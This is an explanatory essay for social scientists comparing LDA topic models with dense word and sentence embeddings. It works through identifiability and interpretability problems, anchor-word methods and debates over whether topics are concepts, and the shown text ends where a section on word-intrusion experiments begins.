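# Interpretable text representations in social science: topic models compared with dense word embeddings

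## What analysts do with text, and two ways to turn it into numbers

Social scientists study speeches, news articles, court opinions, social media posts and answers to open survey questions, often in collections too large for anyone to read. To analyse such a collection statistically, they first need to represent each word or document as numbers. Topic models and dense embeddings are two common ways to do this. A topic model is a statistical model that describes each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. Its output is a list of words for each topic and the share of each document that belongs to each topic. A dense embedding represents a word or text as a list of real numbers, typically hundreds of them and nearly all non-zero.

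A representation is interpretable when a person can tell what its numbers stand for and can check that reading against the texts. Someone who only wants to filter spam may not need this, but a political scientist who reports that a number measures attention to education policy has to justify that claim to colleagues.

### From a research question to a variable

In *Donor activity is associated with US legislators' attention to political issues*, Goel, Malkin and colleagues (2023) studied whether campaign donations change what legislators talk about, using floor speeches from the US House of Representatives between 1995 and 2018. They needed categories of talk but did not list the issues in advance, so they ran latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard topic model, with the number of topics set to 60.

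The software outputs each topic as a numbered list of words, so somebody has to name it. Two political scientists independently read the top words of each topic, along with the speeches in which the topic was most prominent, and wrote a label. They mostly agreed, though one might write "education" where the other wrote "higher education". The team then rechecked its results using only the 48 topics that neither expert judged meaningless or unrelated to policy.

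Assigning speeches to categories took no further reading, since LDA gives every speech a share of every topic. Goel and colleagues averaged these shares over all the speeches a legislator gave. The resulting row of numbers, which they call issue-attention, became the variable to explain. As possible explanations they had party, home state, committee seats, and a list of which of 1,002 political action committees (PACs, the bodies through which companies and unions give money to candidates) had donated to the legislator. They fitted a regression on some legislators, used it to predict the issue-attention of others, and scored each explanation like this:

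% bit reduction = 100 × (U − M) / (U − L)

M is the number of bits needed to encode the held-out legislators' actual topic shares using the regression's predictions. U is the number needed using only the average pattern of the other legislators, and L is the theoretical minimum. A score of 100 would mean perfect prediction. Donor lists scored higher than party, state or committee seats, both over the whole period and in each of the twelve two-year cycles, although the lead was not statistically significant in some cycles. When the researchers gave each legislator the donor list of a random colleague, the predictions became worse than having no information, so the length of the donor lists cannot explain the result.

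A reviewer might then ask whether a different number of topics, such as 45, would have changed the answer, and whether the links between donors and issues make sense. Goel and colleagues reran the analysis with 30, 45, 90 and 120 topics and with three other kinds of topic model, and the main finding held. To check the links, the two political scientists rated two sets of PACs for each issue, the ten with the strongest statistical link to it and ten picked at random, without knowing that the sets differed. They rated the strongly linked PACs as related to the issue far more often, with moderate agreement between the two raters.

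Named categories also let a reader, such as a journalist, trace statistics back to events and look them up. One link in the data connected the topic that an expert had labelled "Education (higher ed)" to a PAC for career colleges. The events behind that link included several speeches against federal education funding by Representative John Kline on February 25 and 26, 2015, and a $5,000 donation from the PAC on February 27. The PAC's average gift in that cycle was about $1,862.

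None of this shows that money changed anyone's speech, and Goel and colleagues take no position on the direction of causation. *The Power Dynamics of Campaign Contributions and Legislative Rhetoric* (2021), a study of energy-sector donations to members of the Senate's energy committee, found that donors responded to what senators said and that senators responded to donors. Answering the original question about change therefore requires both a good measure of speech and evidence about cause.

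Schwitter, Bach and Klamm (2026), in *Text as Data and Causal Inference in Sociology*, write the path from text to variable in a compact form:

Y = g(text), and then Y ~ T + X

Here T is the suspected cause, X stands for other characteristics, and g, which they call the codebook function, turns a text into a label or a score. Variables such as income or party membership are more or less ready to use, but analysts have to build g by deciding how to split the text into words, which model to run, which labels to write and where to draw thresholds. They can keep adjusting those decisions until they get a significant result. To avoid this, Schwitter and colleagues develop g on one part of the texts and estimate the effect on the rest.

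Their own example shows g in its most readable form, a set of written coding rules. Respondents to a German survey had described pictures of ambiguous scenes, and the researchers wanted to know which descriptions implied a crime. They used a tenth of the 5,078 answers to write and test the rules, and student assistants then applied them to the rest by hand. Three coders agreed fairly well on a narrow version of the label (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and better on a broader version (0.87), so the researchers used the broader one. Anyone can read those rules and dispute them. With a topic model or an embedding, an algorithm builds most of g, and the analyst has to find out afterwards what g measures.

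### The table of word counts

Suppose a legislator gives this speech: "The students in my district work by day and study at night. This rule would cut off the loans those students need, and it would close the college that trains our nurses."

The oldest way to turn it into numbers is to count. Analysts usually drop words such as "the" and "would", then build a table with one row for each document and one column for each word in the vocabulary. Wesslen (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Text Analysis for Social Science*, describes this document-term matrix as one of LDA's two inputs, the other being the number of topics. A corner of it might look like this, with two more invented speeches for company:

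| Speech | students | loans | college | nurses | rule | hospital | wheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speech above | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A speech on rural hospitals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| A speech on farm prices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The main advantage of this format is that every column has an obvious meaning, but it discards word order. *From Symbols to Embeddings* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Good, not bad" and "Bad, not good", which have identical counts and opposite meanings. Counting pairs of adjacent words separates the two but adds many more columns. Another common adjustment, tf-idf, multiplies each count by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the word, so that words found everywhere get little weight. Wesslen notes that there are no set rules for preparing the text and that topic models are sensitive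 to how analysts do it.

A real table of this kind has thousands of columns and consists mostly of zeros. It also treats every word as unrelated to every other. A speech about undergraduates and tuition would share no nonzero columns with the one above, although a person would say both are about the same subject. Topic models and embeddings each address this by using information about which words occur together.

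### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced LDA as a model of how a collection of documents might have come about. The story is deliberately artificial. Blei, in *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models*, calls it an "imaginary random process", and it runs as follows:

1. For each of K topics, draw a probability for every word in the vocabulary. This list of probabilities is β. In an education topic, "students" and "college" have high values and "wheat" has a value close to zero.
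2. For each document, draw a set of K topic shares that add up to one. These shares are θ.
3. For each word position in the document, pick a topic at random according to θ, then pick a word at random according to that topic's β.

All documents share the same topics but contain them in different proportions. Blei and Lafferty explain that the "Dirichlet" in the name is the probability distribution used for the draws in steps 1 and 2. Each draw is a set of positive numbers that sum to one, and the distribution's settings control whether the total is spread evenly or concentrated in a few of the numbers.

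The steps imply a simple formula for the chance that a given word position in document d holds the word w:

p(w in d) = Σₖ θ(d,k) × β(k,w)

If a speech is 58% education, and "students" has a probability of 0.03 within the education topic and averages 0.001 in the rest of the mixture, the chance that any given word in the speech is "students" is 0.58 × 0.03 + 0.42 × 0.001, or about 1.8%.

To fit the model, the software starts from the known words and looks for values of θ and β that would make them likely. An exact answer would require summing over every possible assignment of the collection's words to topics, which no computer can do, so the software approximates. Gibbs sampling, the method that Goel and colleagues used, starts from an arbitrary assignment of words to topics and revises it one word at a time. A word tends to move to a topic that is already common in its document and in which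 the same word is common elsewhere in the collection. After many passes, words that often occur in the same documents end up in the same topics, even though nobody defined those topics for the software.

A fitted topic appears in print as a list of its topic words, the words with the highest probability in β. Blei reports a 100-topic model of 17,000 articles from the journal *Science*. In one article, about how many genes an organism needs to survive, only a handful of the topics had a noticeable share. One of them had the topic words "human", "genome", "dna", "genetic" and "genes", and another had "evolution", "evolutionary", "species", "organisms" and "life". A person added the headings "Genetics" and "Evolution" above those lists.

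Some topics are harder to interpret. Blei also shows twenty topics from the *Yale Law Journal*. One contains "employees", "employers", "labor", "union" and "bargaining", and is easy to label. Another contains "argued", "early", "good", "great", "john", "true" and "war", and is hard to label. The same run of the same model produced both, and each would become a column of topic shares unless the analyst removed it.

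Political scientists developed the structural topic model, which extends LDA by letting topic shares, and optionally the words within a topic, vary with facts about each document, such as the speaker's party or the date. An analyst can then estimate within the model how much more one group talks about a topic than another does. With LDA, she would have to compare the groups after fitting the model.

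### Word embeddings

Word embedding models start from a similar idea, that a word's meaning can be learned from the words around it. They use a context window of a few words on either side, whereas LDA uses the whole document. With a window of three, the context of "loans" in the invented speech is "cut", "off", "the", "those", "students" and "need". The software slides the window along the entire collection and gathers millions of pairs, each made up of a word and one of its context words.

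The program most popular among social scientists is word2vec, according to Matsui and Ferrara (2022), in *Word Embedding for Social Sciences*, usually in the version known as skip-gram with negative sampling. Each word w gets a vector v(w), a list of numbers that are random at the outset, and each context word c gets a vector u(c). Training adjusts all of them to make this sum as large as possible:

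Σ { log σ(v(w)·u(c)) + k × E[log σ(−v(n)·u(c))] }

The sum runs over all observed pairs (w, c). The dot product v(w)·u(c) multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The first term is larger when the vectors give a high probability to observed pairs, such as "loans" with "students". In the second term, n is a noise word drawn at random, k is the number of noise words drawn for each observed pair, and E is an average over the draws. This term is larger when the vectors give a low probability to made-up pairs, such as "wheat" with "students".

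Matsui and Ferrara call this prediction task a "fake" problem because the analyst discards the predictions and keeps only the vectors v(w). The vectors are useful because words that appear in similar contexts, such as "college" and "university", need similar vectors to score well against the same context vectors. GloVe, the other well-known method, produces similar results by first counting how often each pair of words occurs together in the whole collection. It then fits the vectors so that the dot product for a pair, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of that count.

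What comes out is one row for each word, often of 300 numbers. Analysts compare two rows a and b by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of vector a. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1 whatever their lengths, so (2, 1) and (4, 2) count as identical. Vectors at right angles, such as (2, 1) and (−1, 2), have a cosine of 0. The words with the highest cosine to a given word are its nearest neighbours, and a list of them is an embedding's closest equivalent to a list of topic words. Using cosine is a convention. Matsui and Ferrara ran a small experiment in which common similarity measures agreed in the aggregate but could still give different results.

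The individual coordinates, or dimensions, have no such list, because rotating the whole space leaves every cosine unchanged. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers usually have "no idea about the exact meaning" of each dimension. However, embeddings show relations that counts do not, such as that "king" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman".

In most of the social science papers that Matsui and Ferrara surveyed, researchers used the vectors to build a variable that stands in for a theoretical concept. Some researchers use vectors already trained on a large general collection such as Google News, which suits questions about a culture at large. Others train vectors on their own texts, such as those from central banks or judges, to capture how words are used in those texts in particular. For the donations question, an analyst could train one set of vectors on the speeches of legislators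 with many energy donors and another on everyone else's, then compare the words nearest to "drilling" in each set.

### Embeddings of sentences and documents

Word2vec gives each word a single vector, so "close" has the same vector in "close the college" and "a close vote". To get a vector for an entire speech, an analyst can average the vectors of its words. This works tolerably for short texts but again ignores word order.

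Language models have largely replaced that shortcut. These are neural networks trained to predict missing or upcoming words in very large amounts of text. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. Many layers of computation then revise each token's vector based on the other tokens, so "close" gets a different vector next to "college" than next to "vote". The software then averages the token vectors, or takes the vector of one designated token, to get a single row for the text.

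Models intended for this purpose are usually trained further on pairs of texts. This training raises the cosine for pairs that belong together, such as a sentence and its paraphrase, and lowers it for pairs that do not. As a result, a speech about undergraduates and tuition can have a high cosine with one about students and loans, even if they share no content words. The row has a fixed length, from a few hundred to a few thousand numbers depending on the model, whether the text is a sentence or several pages.

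Researchers can also combine the two approaches by using embeddings to build topics. Goel and colleagues did this in one of the three alternative models in their robustness checks.

### One speech in both forms

Here is the invented speech again, first as a 60-topic model might represent it. All the figures are made up for illustration.

| Label (written by a person) | Topic words (from β) | Share of the speech (from θ) |
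|---|---|---|
| Higher education | students, college, education, loans, university | 0.58 |
| Health care | health, care, patients, hospital, nurses | 0.14 |
| Regulation | rule, agency, regulations, federal, compliance | 0.13 |
| Jobs | work, workers, jobs, wages, training | 0.09 |
| The other 56 topics together | | 0.06 |

And here is the same speech as a language model might embed it, showing the first eight of 768 numbers:

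(0.021, −0.047, 0.113, 0.008, −0.062, 0.035, −0.090, 0.017, …)

A reviewer might object that the speech is not about health care at all, and that the 14% in the table comes from the word "nurses". That would be a reasonable objection, and the analyst could check how many other speeches have the same problem. The third number in the embedding row can't be challenged in this way. If it rose from 0.113 to 0.213, nobody could tell from the number alone what had changed in the speech. The row is informative only when compared with other rows. For example, its cosine might be 0.8 with a speech on for-profit colleges and 0.1 with one on wheat prices. In a regression like that of Goel and colleagues, a coefficient on the first topic can be interpreted in terms of higher education, but a coefficient on the third coordinate has no such interpretation.

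The table leaves out some information, though. If "protect" replaced "cut off" and "save" replaced "close", the speaker would support the rule. The topic shares would barely change, because LDA works from word counts and most of the words are the same. The language model computes its row from the words in their order, so the embedding could reflect the reversal. The analyst would have to test whether it does so strongly enough to measure support and opposition.

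### How widely social scientists use each

Social scientists routinely use topic models. In *Beyond Standardization*, Bernhard-Harrer, Tolochko and Boomgaarden call topic modelling a popular method for finding themes in text, and add that missing validation feeds scepticism about computational methods in general. New studies continue to appear in leading journals such as Sociological Science, where Labussière and Bol (2026) used a topic model to look for skill profiles across occupations. In business research, *A Neural Topic Method Using a Large-Language-Model-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes topic modelling as a central tool for building explanatory variables from reviews, social media and survey answers, but says that existing versions measure poorly.

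Embeddings came later and have become more widely used. Chen and colleagues reviewed more than 400 articles from six publication venues and found that, as of 2021, embeddings had drawn growing attention over the previous decade. In a survey last updated in June 2024, Matsui and Ferrara found word2vec in fields from management to the study of poetry. In 2026, Schwitter and colleagues listed topic models and embeddings, along with hand coding and dictionaries, as ordinary ways to turn text into an outcome variable.

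In a review in the *Kölner Zeitschrift für Soziologie und Sozialpsychologie*, Hurtado Bodell, Keuschnigg and colleagues (2026) sort such methods by where the categories come from. According to a summary by Linköping University (2026), researchers using theory-first approaches must specify in advance what they will measure, those using data-first approaches let features emerge from the text and interpret them later, and a third group of approaches mixes the two. Goel and colleagues' use of LDA is data-first, and so is training an embedding on raw speeches and exploring it through nearest neighbours.

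## The theoretical case for readable representations, and its limits

In data-first work, the numbers in some representations are much easier to interpret than those in others. Part of the reason is mathematical, and part depends on what one thinks meaning is.

### A working definition

One way to define interpretability is by what a person can do with a representation. Its units might be topics, coordinates or anything else an analyst reports on. A representation is interpretable to the extent that someone can:

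1. name a unit from the evidence for it, such as its topic words and the documents in which it is most prominent
2. predict from that name which new texts the unit will apply to
3. trace a reported result back to the texts that produced it

A measure needs all three, because any of them can fail while the others hold. For example, one coordinate of an embedding might predict a legislator's party very well, but a political scientist who cannot tell what that coordinate represents still cannot say what the parties differ on.

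A topic's label can also be wrong. Shadrova, in *Topic models do not model topics*, imagines a topic with the words "news", "journalist", "TV", "station", "broadcast", "report", "article", "host", "radio" and "cat". Most people would call it a media topic and overlook the last word. But a document's share of the topic depends on every word in the topic. If the next words are "food", "bed", "dog", "walk" and "fun", some of the documents with a high share of "media" will be about pets. A word intrusion test, in which people pick out the word that does not belong, uses only the first few words of a topic and could miss this. An analyst could detect the problem by using the label to predict which new articles will score highly on the topic, then reading them.

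Even a well-named measure that works well on new texts can produce a misleading result. For example, one party might seem to talk more about education only because one of its members reads the same statement about a local college into the record every week. A reader has to trace the reported difference back to the speeches behind it to discover this.

### Why the coordinates of an embedding have no fixed meaning

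Word2vec's training objective depends on the word vectors v(w) and the context vectors u(c) only through their dot products, v(w)·u(c). Any change to the vectors that preserves all these products therefore has no effect on how well the model fits the data.

Rotation is such a change. In a two-dimensional embedding, for example, "loans" might have the word vector (1, 0) and "students" the context vector (0.8, 0.6). Their inner product is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Rotating a vector (x, y) by 45 degrees gives ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2), so the new vectors are about (0.707, 0.707) and (0.141, 0.990). Every coordinate has changed, but the inner product is 0.707 × 0.141 + 0.707 × 0.990, which is still 0.8. Rotating all the vectors together, by any angle, preserves the inner product of every pair.

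The data give no reason to prefer one set of word embedding coordinates to another, because rotating the whole space leaves the fit to the text unchanged. If one coordinate of a 300-dimensional embedding happened to line up with education, a rotation could spread education over all 300. The orientation after training depends on accidents such as the random starting values. Sentence embeddings whose training objective depends only on cosines can also be rotated freely, because applying the same rotation to every output leaves all the cosines unchanged.

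The problem extends beyond rotations. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) point out in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* that the objectives of word2vec, GloVe and latent semantic analysis (an older method that compresses a table of word counts) depend on the word and context vectors only through their products. An analyst could therefore multiply every word vector by any invertible matrix A, and every context vector by the inverse of A's transpose, without changing any product.

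This is worse for interpretation than rotation, because it changes the cosines between words. Suppose the example also includes "grants", with the word vector (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine with "loans" is 0.8. Tripling the second coordinate of every word vector and dividing the second coordinate of every context vector by three leaves the dot product of each word vector and context vector unchanged. But "grants" moves to (0.8, 1.8), and its cosine with "loans" falls to 0.41. A word's nearest neighbours can also change.

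Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling are sure to preserve the cosines between word vectors. Carrington and colleagues count 90,000 free parameters in the transformations that leave the fit of a 300-dimensional embedding unchanged, of which 45,149 alter cosines. They warn that when one embedding scores higher than another on tests of word similarity, the difference may come from an arbitrary choice among solutions that fit equally well.

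A statistical model is identified if no two different sets of parameter values give the data the same probabilities. Embeddings are not identified. Penalizing long vectors partly fixes this by ruling out stretches like the one above. But Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, note that the penalty still allows every rotation, since turning a vector does not change its length. This causes trouble when they try to measure uncertainty by averaging over all the plausible embeddings of a text collection. Flipping the sign of every number in an embedding gives an equally good one, so the average is zero.

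They solve this by fixing the context vectors of K words in a K-dimensional model, which means fixing K² numbers, or 90,000 for an embedding with 300 dimensions. They prove that the restricted skip-gram model can fit any text as well as the original and that each fit then has only one set of values, so coordinates from different runs of their sampler can be compared. But they take the fixed values from a preliminary fit, and the choice of words made no difference to their results, so the coordinates are stable but still have no particular meaning.

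### Why topics are more constrained, and still not unique

LDA also multiplies two sets of unknown numbers, the topic shares θ and the word probabilities β, but it has less of this problem because shares and probabilities cannot be negative and must sum to one. Most transformations break those rules. Suppose a two-topic model gives one speech shares of 0.58 and 0.42, and another speech shares of 0.2 and 0.8. A 45-degree rotation turns the first pair into 0.11 and 0.71, which sum to only 0.82, and the second into −0.42 and 0.71, the first of which is negative.

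*Stochastic Matrix Factorization* (Adams, 2016) shows that, without constraints, a model with R topics leaves R² numbers undetermined. Requiring the numbers to sum to one reduces this to R(R − 1), which for 60 topics is a drop from 3,600 to only 3,540. Most of the restriction comes from the ban on negative numbers, which limits the values the remaining numbers can take.

An analyst can subtract a little of a farming topic's vocabulary from an education topic and rescale the result without changing the fit, provided the topic shares change to compensate. She can continue until some word's probability in the education topic reaches zero. If "wheat" already has a probability of zero there, she cannot subtract anything. The shares cannot fall below zero either. Adams shows that, with two topics, the solution is unique if each topic has a word that never occurs in the other topic and a document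 that contains none of the other topic.

Real collections may not meet these conditions. Here is an invented case with a vocabulary of two words, "college" and "wheat". "College" makes up 70% of the words in the first speech and 20% in the second. All three solutions in the table reproduce those figures exactly.

| Solution | Probability of "college" in topic 1 | Probability of "college" in topic 2 | Share of topic 1 in the first speech | Share of topic 1 in the second speech |
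|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In solution A, both speakers divide their time between education and farming. In solution C, each speaker sticks to a single topic, and the topics have mixed vocabularies. A researcher asking how focused the speakers were would get opposite answers from the two solutions.

Ke, Montiel Olea and Nesbit (2024), in *Robust machine learning algorithms for text analysis*, prove that LDA generally has multiple solutions that fit equally well, even ignoring how the topics are numbered. This happens whenever every word has at least a small probability in every topic and no topic is a combination of the others. Under LDA's usual assumptions, such topics arise with probability one. Collecting more documents does not necessarily solve the problem.

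When two solutions fit the data equally well, the choice between them in practice depends on the prior, the assumption about likely values that the software combines with the data. A larger collection does not change this. In LDA, the prior is the Dirichlet distribution and its settings, which analysts often leave at their defaults.

To find out how much this matters, Ke and colleagues revisited a 2018 study by Hansen, McMahon and Prat of the committee that sets US interest rates. The study examined how the committee's discussions changed after the Federal Reserve decided in October 1993 to publish transcripts of its meetings. One measure was the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared topic shares, which equals 1 when a discussion has only one topic. (For the first speech in the table, it is 0.58 under solution A and 1 under solution C.) With standard LDA, the estimated increase in the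 index was 31%, with a 95% interval from 29% to 33%. When Ke and colleagues allowed every prior that implied the same word probabilities, the estimate ranged from 23% to 32%, and the interval widened to between 19% and 35%. The results still supported the conclusion that discussions became more concentrated, but the estimate was far less precise than the original interval suggested. Some of the other quantities they examined were less robust.

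Another response is to add an assumption that removes the problem. In *Learning Topic Models*, Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012) build an algorithm on separability, the condition that every topic has an anchor word, which occurs in that topic and no other. They say that real collections usually satisfy this condition. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) likewise describes the topic model as uniquely defined under a mild anchor-word condition and non-identifiable without one. In the table, the condition would select solution A.

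Ke and colleagues are more cautious. If the analyst assumes anchor words and there are none, the estimates may not correspond to anything meaningful. Even if anchor words exist, ordinary LDA does not require topics to have them, so it may produce a different solution.

Topics are still much easier to interpret than embedding coordinates. A person could read and name the word lists in each solution in the table, whereas a rotated embedding is as unreadable as the original. But because all the solutions are readable, a topic's readability is no evidence that it is the right one.

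### Fixing dimensions with anchor words

If the coordinates of an embedding are arbitrary, an analyst could choose them to suit the research question. *Identification, Interpretability, and Bayesian Word Embeddings* (Lauretig, 2019) proposes doing this with anchor words in a different sense, meaning words whose positions the analyst sets in advance.

The idea comes from political scientists who estimate legislators' ideological positions from their votes. Their models have the same rotation problem, and one solution is to fix the positions of a few well-known legislators. In one two-dimensional model of the US Senate, researchers fixed both coordinates for Jesse Helms on the right, Ted Kennedy on the left and Lincoln Chafee in the center. These six fixed coordinates match the general rule of K(K + 1) for K dimensions.

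An embedding with 50 dimensions would need 2,550 fixed numbers by that rule, and no theory specifies that many. Lauretig therefore has the analyst choose only the pairs of words that matter to the question. To measure how warlike a text is, the analyst gives "war" the value 1 and "peace" the value −1 on one dimension. An algorithm picks anchors for the remaining dimensions by finding words with very low cosine similarity to each other, and a transformation then fits the whole embedding to the anchors.

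Every word now has a value on the war–peace dimension. To score a document, the analyst multiplies each word's count by its value and adds the results. Suppose "war" has a value of 1, "troops" 0.4 and "peace" −1. A text that contains "war" twice and "troops" and "peace" once each would score 2 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.4. The analyst can then use the scores in a regression, where a one-unit difference is interpretable in a way that a one-unit difference in a raw embedding coordinate is not.

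Lauretig first tried this on 58 inaugural addresses by US presidents, with "international" and "domestic" as anchors. The addresses became less international after 1945, although theories of international relations suggest they should have become more so when the United States became the dominant power. Leaving out Franklin Roosevelt's addresses did not change the result. A structural topic model of the same speeches showed no change. Lauretig concludes that embeddings can recover patterns that topic models miss.

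The evidence for that is thin. With the anchors, the words closest to "peace" were "practices", "meeting", "strife" and "inspiring". Without them, the closest words were "world", "nations", "war" and "strength", which look more sensible, although Lauretig considers the anchored version easier to interpret. Given the mathematics above, the neighbours may have changed because moving an embedding to fit its anchors generally takes more than a rotation, so it can change the cosines. The scores also depend on length, since a longer speech has more words to add up, and Lauretig does not mention correcting for this.

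The second test scored American diplomatic documents from 1964 to 1966 on the war–peace dimension. When the documents from one two-week period were more warlike, the *New York Times* tended to report more hostile American actions in the following two weeks. Lauretig takes this as a sign that the measure is valid, and it does offer some support. But both series rose as the United States became more involved in Vietnam, and two rising series will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated.

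With anchors, the analyst names a dimension before seeing the evidence. This makes naming easy, but how well the dimension predicts still has to be tested. A word's position between "war" and "peace" could reflect how warlike it is, or just that it appears in military reports. Most researchers pursue a similar goal without changing the coordinates, by drawing an axis of meaning through the embedding space, which raises the same question.

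### Whether topics are concepts

Shadrova rejects the assumption, made so far in this discussion, that a good topic must correspond to something a social scientist would recognise as a subject. In her view, a topic is a group of words that tend to occur in the same documents, while a theme is something a reader constructs using knowledge from outside the text.

She gives the example of a sentence that reports the death of a king and then of a queen. A linguist may take its topic to be first the king and then the queen, a literary scholar could read it as about grief, and a social scientist might choose royalty or death. The word "grief" does not appear, and counting the words would not show which of these categories a researcher needs. Two texts can also have nearly the same words when only one is a joke, as with "There was a medical doctor on the plane. He could not help" and the same story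 about a doctor of philosophy.

Shadrova also doubts that topic shares measure how much a text is about something. In "Johan is a cat", one word in four is "cat". In "Johan is a cat, but Katharina is not a cat", the proportion is two in ten, but it is hard to say whether the second sentence is less about cats. "Johan is a feline" does not contain the word at all. Reporting that attention to an issue doubled from 1% to 2% means assuming that meaning grows in proportion to word counts.

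As evidence that this matters in practice, she cites a comparison by Gillings and Hardie. They labelled 20 LDA topics from a set of news articles by looking at the word lists, then identified the themes of the same articles by close reading. Only one label matched, "wind farm development in Scotland". The topic they had labelled "community" was about "terrorism", and the one labelled "farming and agriculture" was about "environmentally-friendly shopping". This is a serious reason not to label topics from word lists alone, but it applies less to studies such as that of Goel and colleagues, whose experts also read the speeches in which each topic was most prominent.

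Some of Shadrova's arguments are weaker than others. She says LDA makes topics as distinct from one another as possible, but it fits topics that make the observed words probable. She also objects that one common program keeps only the 10,000 most frequent words, which would discard 83% of the vocabulary in a set of German constitutional court decisions. The discarded words are rare, though, and make up a much smaller part of the running text. Her points about themes and shares do not depend on either claim.

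In *Humanistic interpretation and machine learning*, Pääkkönen and Ylikoski (2020) offer a way to tell which studies are vulnerable. They distinguish topic realism, the view that a model can measure things such as frames or discourses as they exist in the texts, from topic instrumentalism, the view that a model only finds patterns of words that help researchers decide what to read.

DiMaggio and colleagues took a realist approach in their 2013 study of how American newspapers covered public arts funding. They fitted 12 topics to 7,958 articles, interpreted three as frames that presented the subject as a conflict, and found that the share of words in those frames rose sharply in 1988 and 1989. Törnberg and Törnberg took an instrumentalist approach in their 2016 study of a Swedish internet forum. They used 20 topics to find posts that discussed both Islam and feminism, then read the posts.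 They concluded from this reading that forum members used gender inequality to attack Islam. Some incoherent topics would have wasted some of their time and perhaps caused them to miss some posts, but would not have made any number in their conclusion wrong.

Shadrova's objection therefore applies mainly to realists. They can reply by validating their topics, for example by checking whether a conflict frame becomes more common during known controversies, as DiMaggio and colleagues did. But Pääkkönen and Ylikoski argue that such checks depend on an understanding of the texts that the model cannot supply. Researchers have to decide which events count as controversies and how the frame's frequency should change during them, and those with different backgrounds may disagree. Pääkkönen and Ylikoski also observe that researchers tend to sound like realists when they are optimistic about their models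 and like instrumentalists when challenged.

They argue that modelling does add a wider view and a more open process. A model can reveal unexpected patterns in collections too large for anyone to read. It also ranks the documents for each topic, so critics can see whether the quoted passages are typical or hand-picked. Other researchers can rerun the model on the same data, change its settings and find the documents they interpret differently. All this requires the people in the debate to understand roughly how the model works.

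The two sides disagree about how the arts-funding study chose its model. DiMaggio and colleagues fitted five models, with between 8 and 12 topics, and chose the one that most clearly showed government support for the arts as problematic. Shadrova warns that adjusting the number of topics until the result looks right invites confirmation bias, and this seems a clear example. Pääkkönen and Ylikoski consider the same choice transparent, because the researchers reported it and anyone who objects can fit the 8-topic model and compare. Shadrova wants a model that describes the texts better than its rivals do, and doubts that anyone can compare enough models to find it. Pääkkönen and Ylikoski ask only that other people can see how the researchers reached their interpretation and argue with it. Topic models can meet this lower standard, but a study that reports topic shares as measurements needs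 more than openness about how it got them.

### Meaning as a matter of position

Another theoretical objection, from the other direction, is that nobody should expect the coordinates of an embedding to have names. Arseniev-Koehler (2021), in *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, compares embeddings with linguistic structuralism, a century-old theory that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words in the language, not from the things it refers to. "Good", for example, gets its meaning from its contrast with "evil".

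Embeddings fit well with the view that meaning is relational. Training positions each word's vector according to the words that appear near it, and analysts can interpret the vector only by comparing it with others. On this view, the distances between vectors carry the meaning, and the coordinates only record those distances. Similarly, turning a street map upside down changes the coordinates of every building but not the distance between the school and the station.

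How much of the theory a researcher has to accept depends on how she understands the link between use and meaning. In the weak version, how people use a word correlates with its meaning, whatever meaning may be, while in the strong version the pattern of use is the meaning. Arseniev-Koehler points out that many applied studies need only the weak version, since they treat the vectors as a convenient tool and make no claim about how people understand words.

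An old objection to the strong reading is that people connect words to things they have seen, felt and done, while a model that learns only from text cannot. For example, people know which words go with "recession", but they can also recognise a particular recession in a chart of stock prices. Arseniev-Koehler replies that some words, such as "epistemic" and "subjective", hardly refer to anything one could see or touch, so people probably learn them largely from other words. She suggests a middle position, in which people learn part of a word's meaning from language and part from elsewhere.

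Experiments with other kinds of data support her. In word2vec trained on text, the nearest neighbours of "apple" include "pear", "fruit" and "berry". When researchers also trained a version on sounds, the neighbours became "bite", "snack", "chips" and "chew". Both lists make sense, so even a purely relational measure depends on which relations the training data record.

Another objection is that a word with several senses, such as "depression" in economics and medicine, may not have a single position. Language models avoid this problem by giving each occurrence of a word its own vector. In a 2019 study that Arseniev-Koehler cites, Ethayarajh found that, on average, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors across contexts. Yet other studies from the same period found that fixed vectors did nearly as well as context-specific ones on many practical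 tasks. How stable a word's meaning is may therefore depend on the word and the research question.

The relational view is a good answer to the complaint that coordinates have no names, but it works only if the distances are fixed. Carrington and colleagues show that the basic training objective does not fix them. In the example with "loans" and "grants", the cosine fell from 0.8 to 0.41 although the model fitted the text equally well. A penalty on the length of the vectors removes that freedom, so a researcher who relies on distances has reason to check whether the software applies one.

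Distances also have to meet the same three requirements as any other measure. People can name a list of nearest neighbours and test the name on new texts. Tracing a distance back to specific texts is harder. An analyst can go straight from a high topic share to the documents that have it, but a cosine summarises every context in which either word appears. If "drilling" is close to "jobs" in some legislators' speeches, she can look up passages that contain both words but may find none, because two words can be close without ever appearing in the same speech.

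## Experiments asking people to spot the odd word out

Experiments can test whether people can name a topic or a dimension from its most prominent words. Asking judges whether a list of words makes sense encourages generous answers, because a determined reader can find a theme in many lists. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) instead gave judges a task with a right answer. They note that most earlier papers on topic models had either printed example topics or simply asserted that the topics were meaningful.

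### Odd words and odd topics

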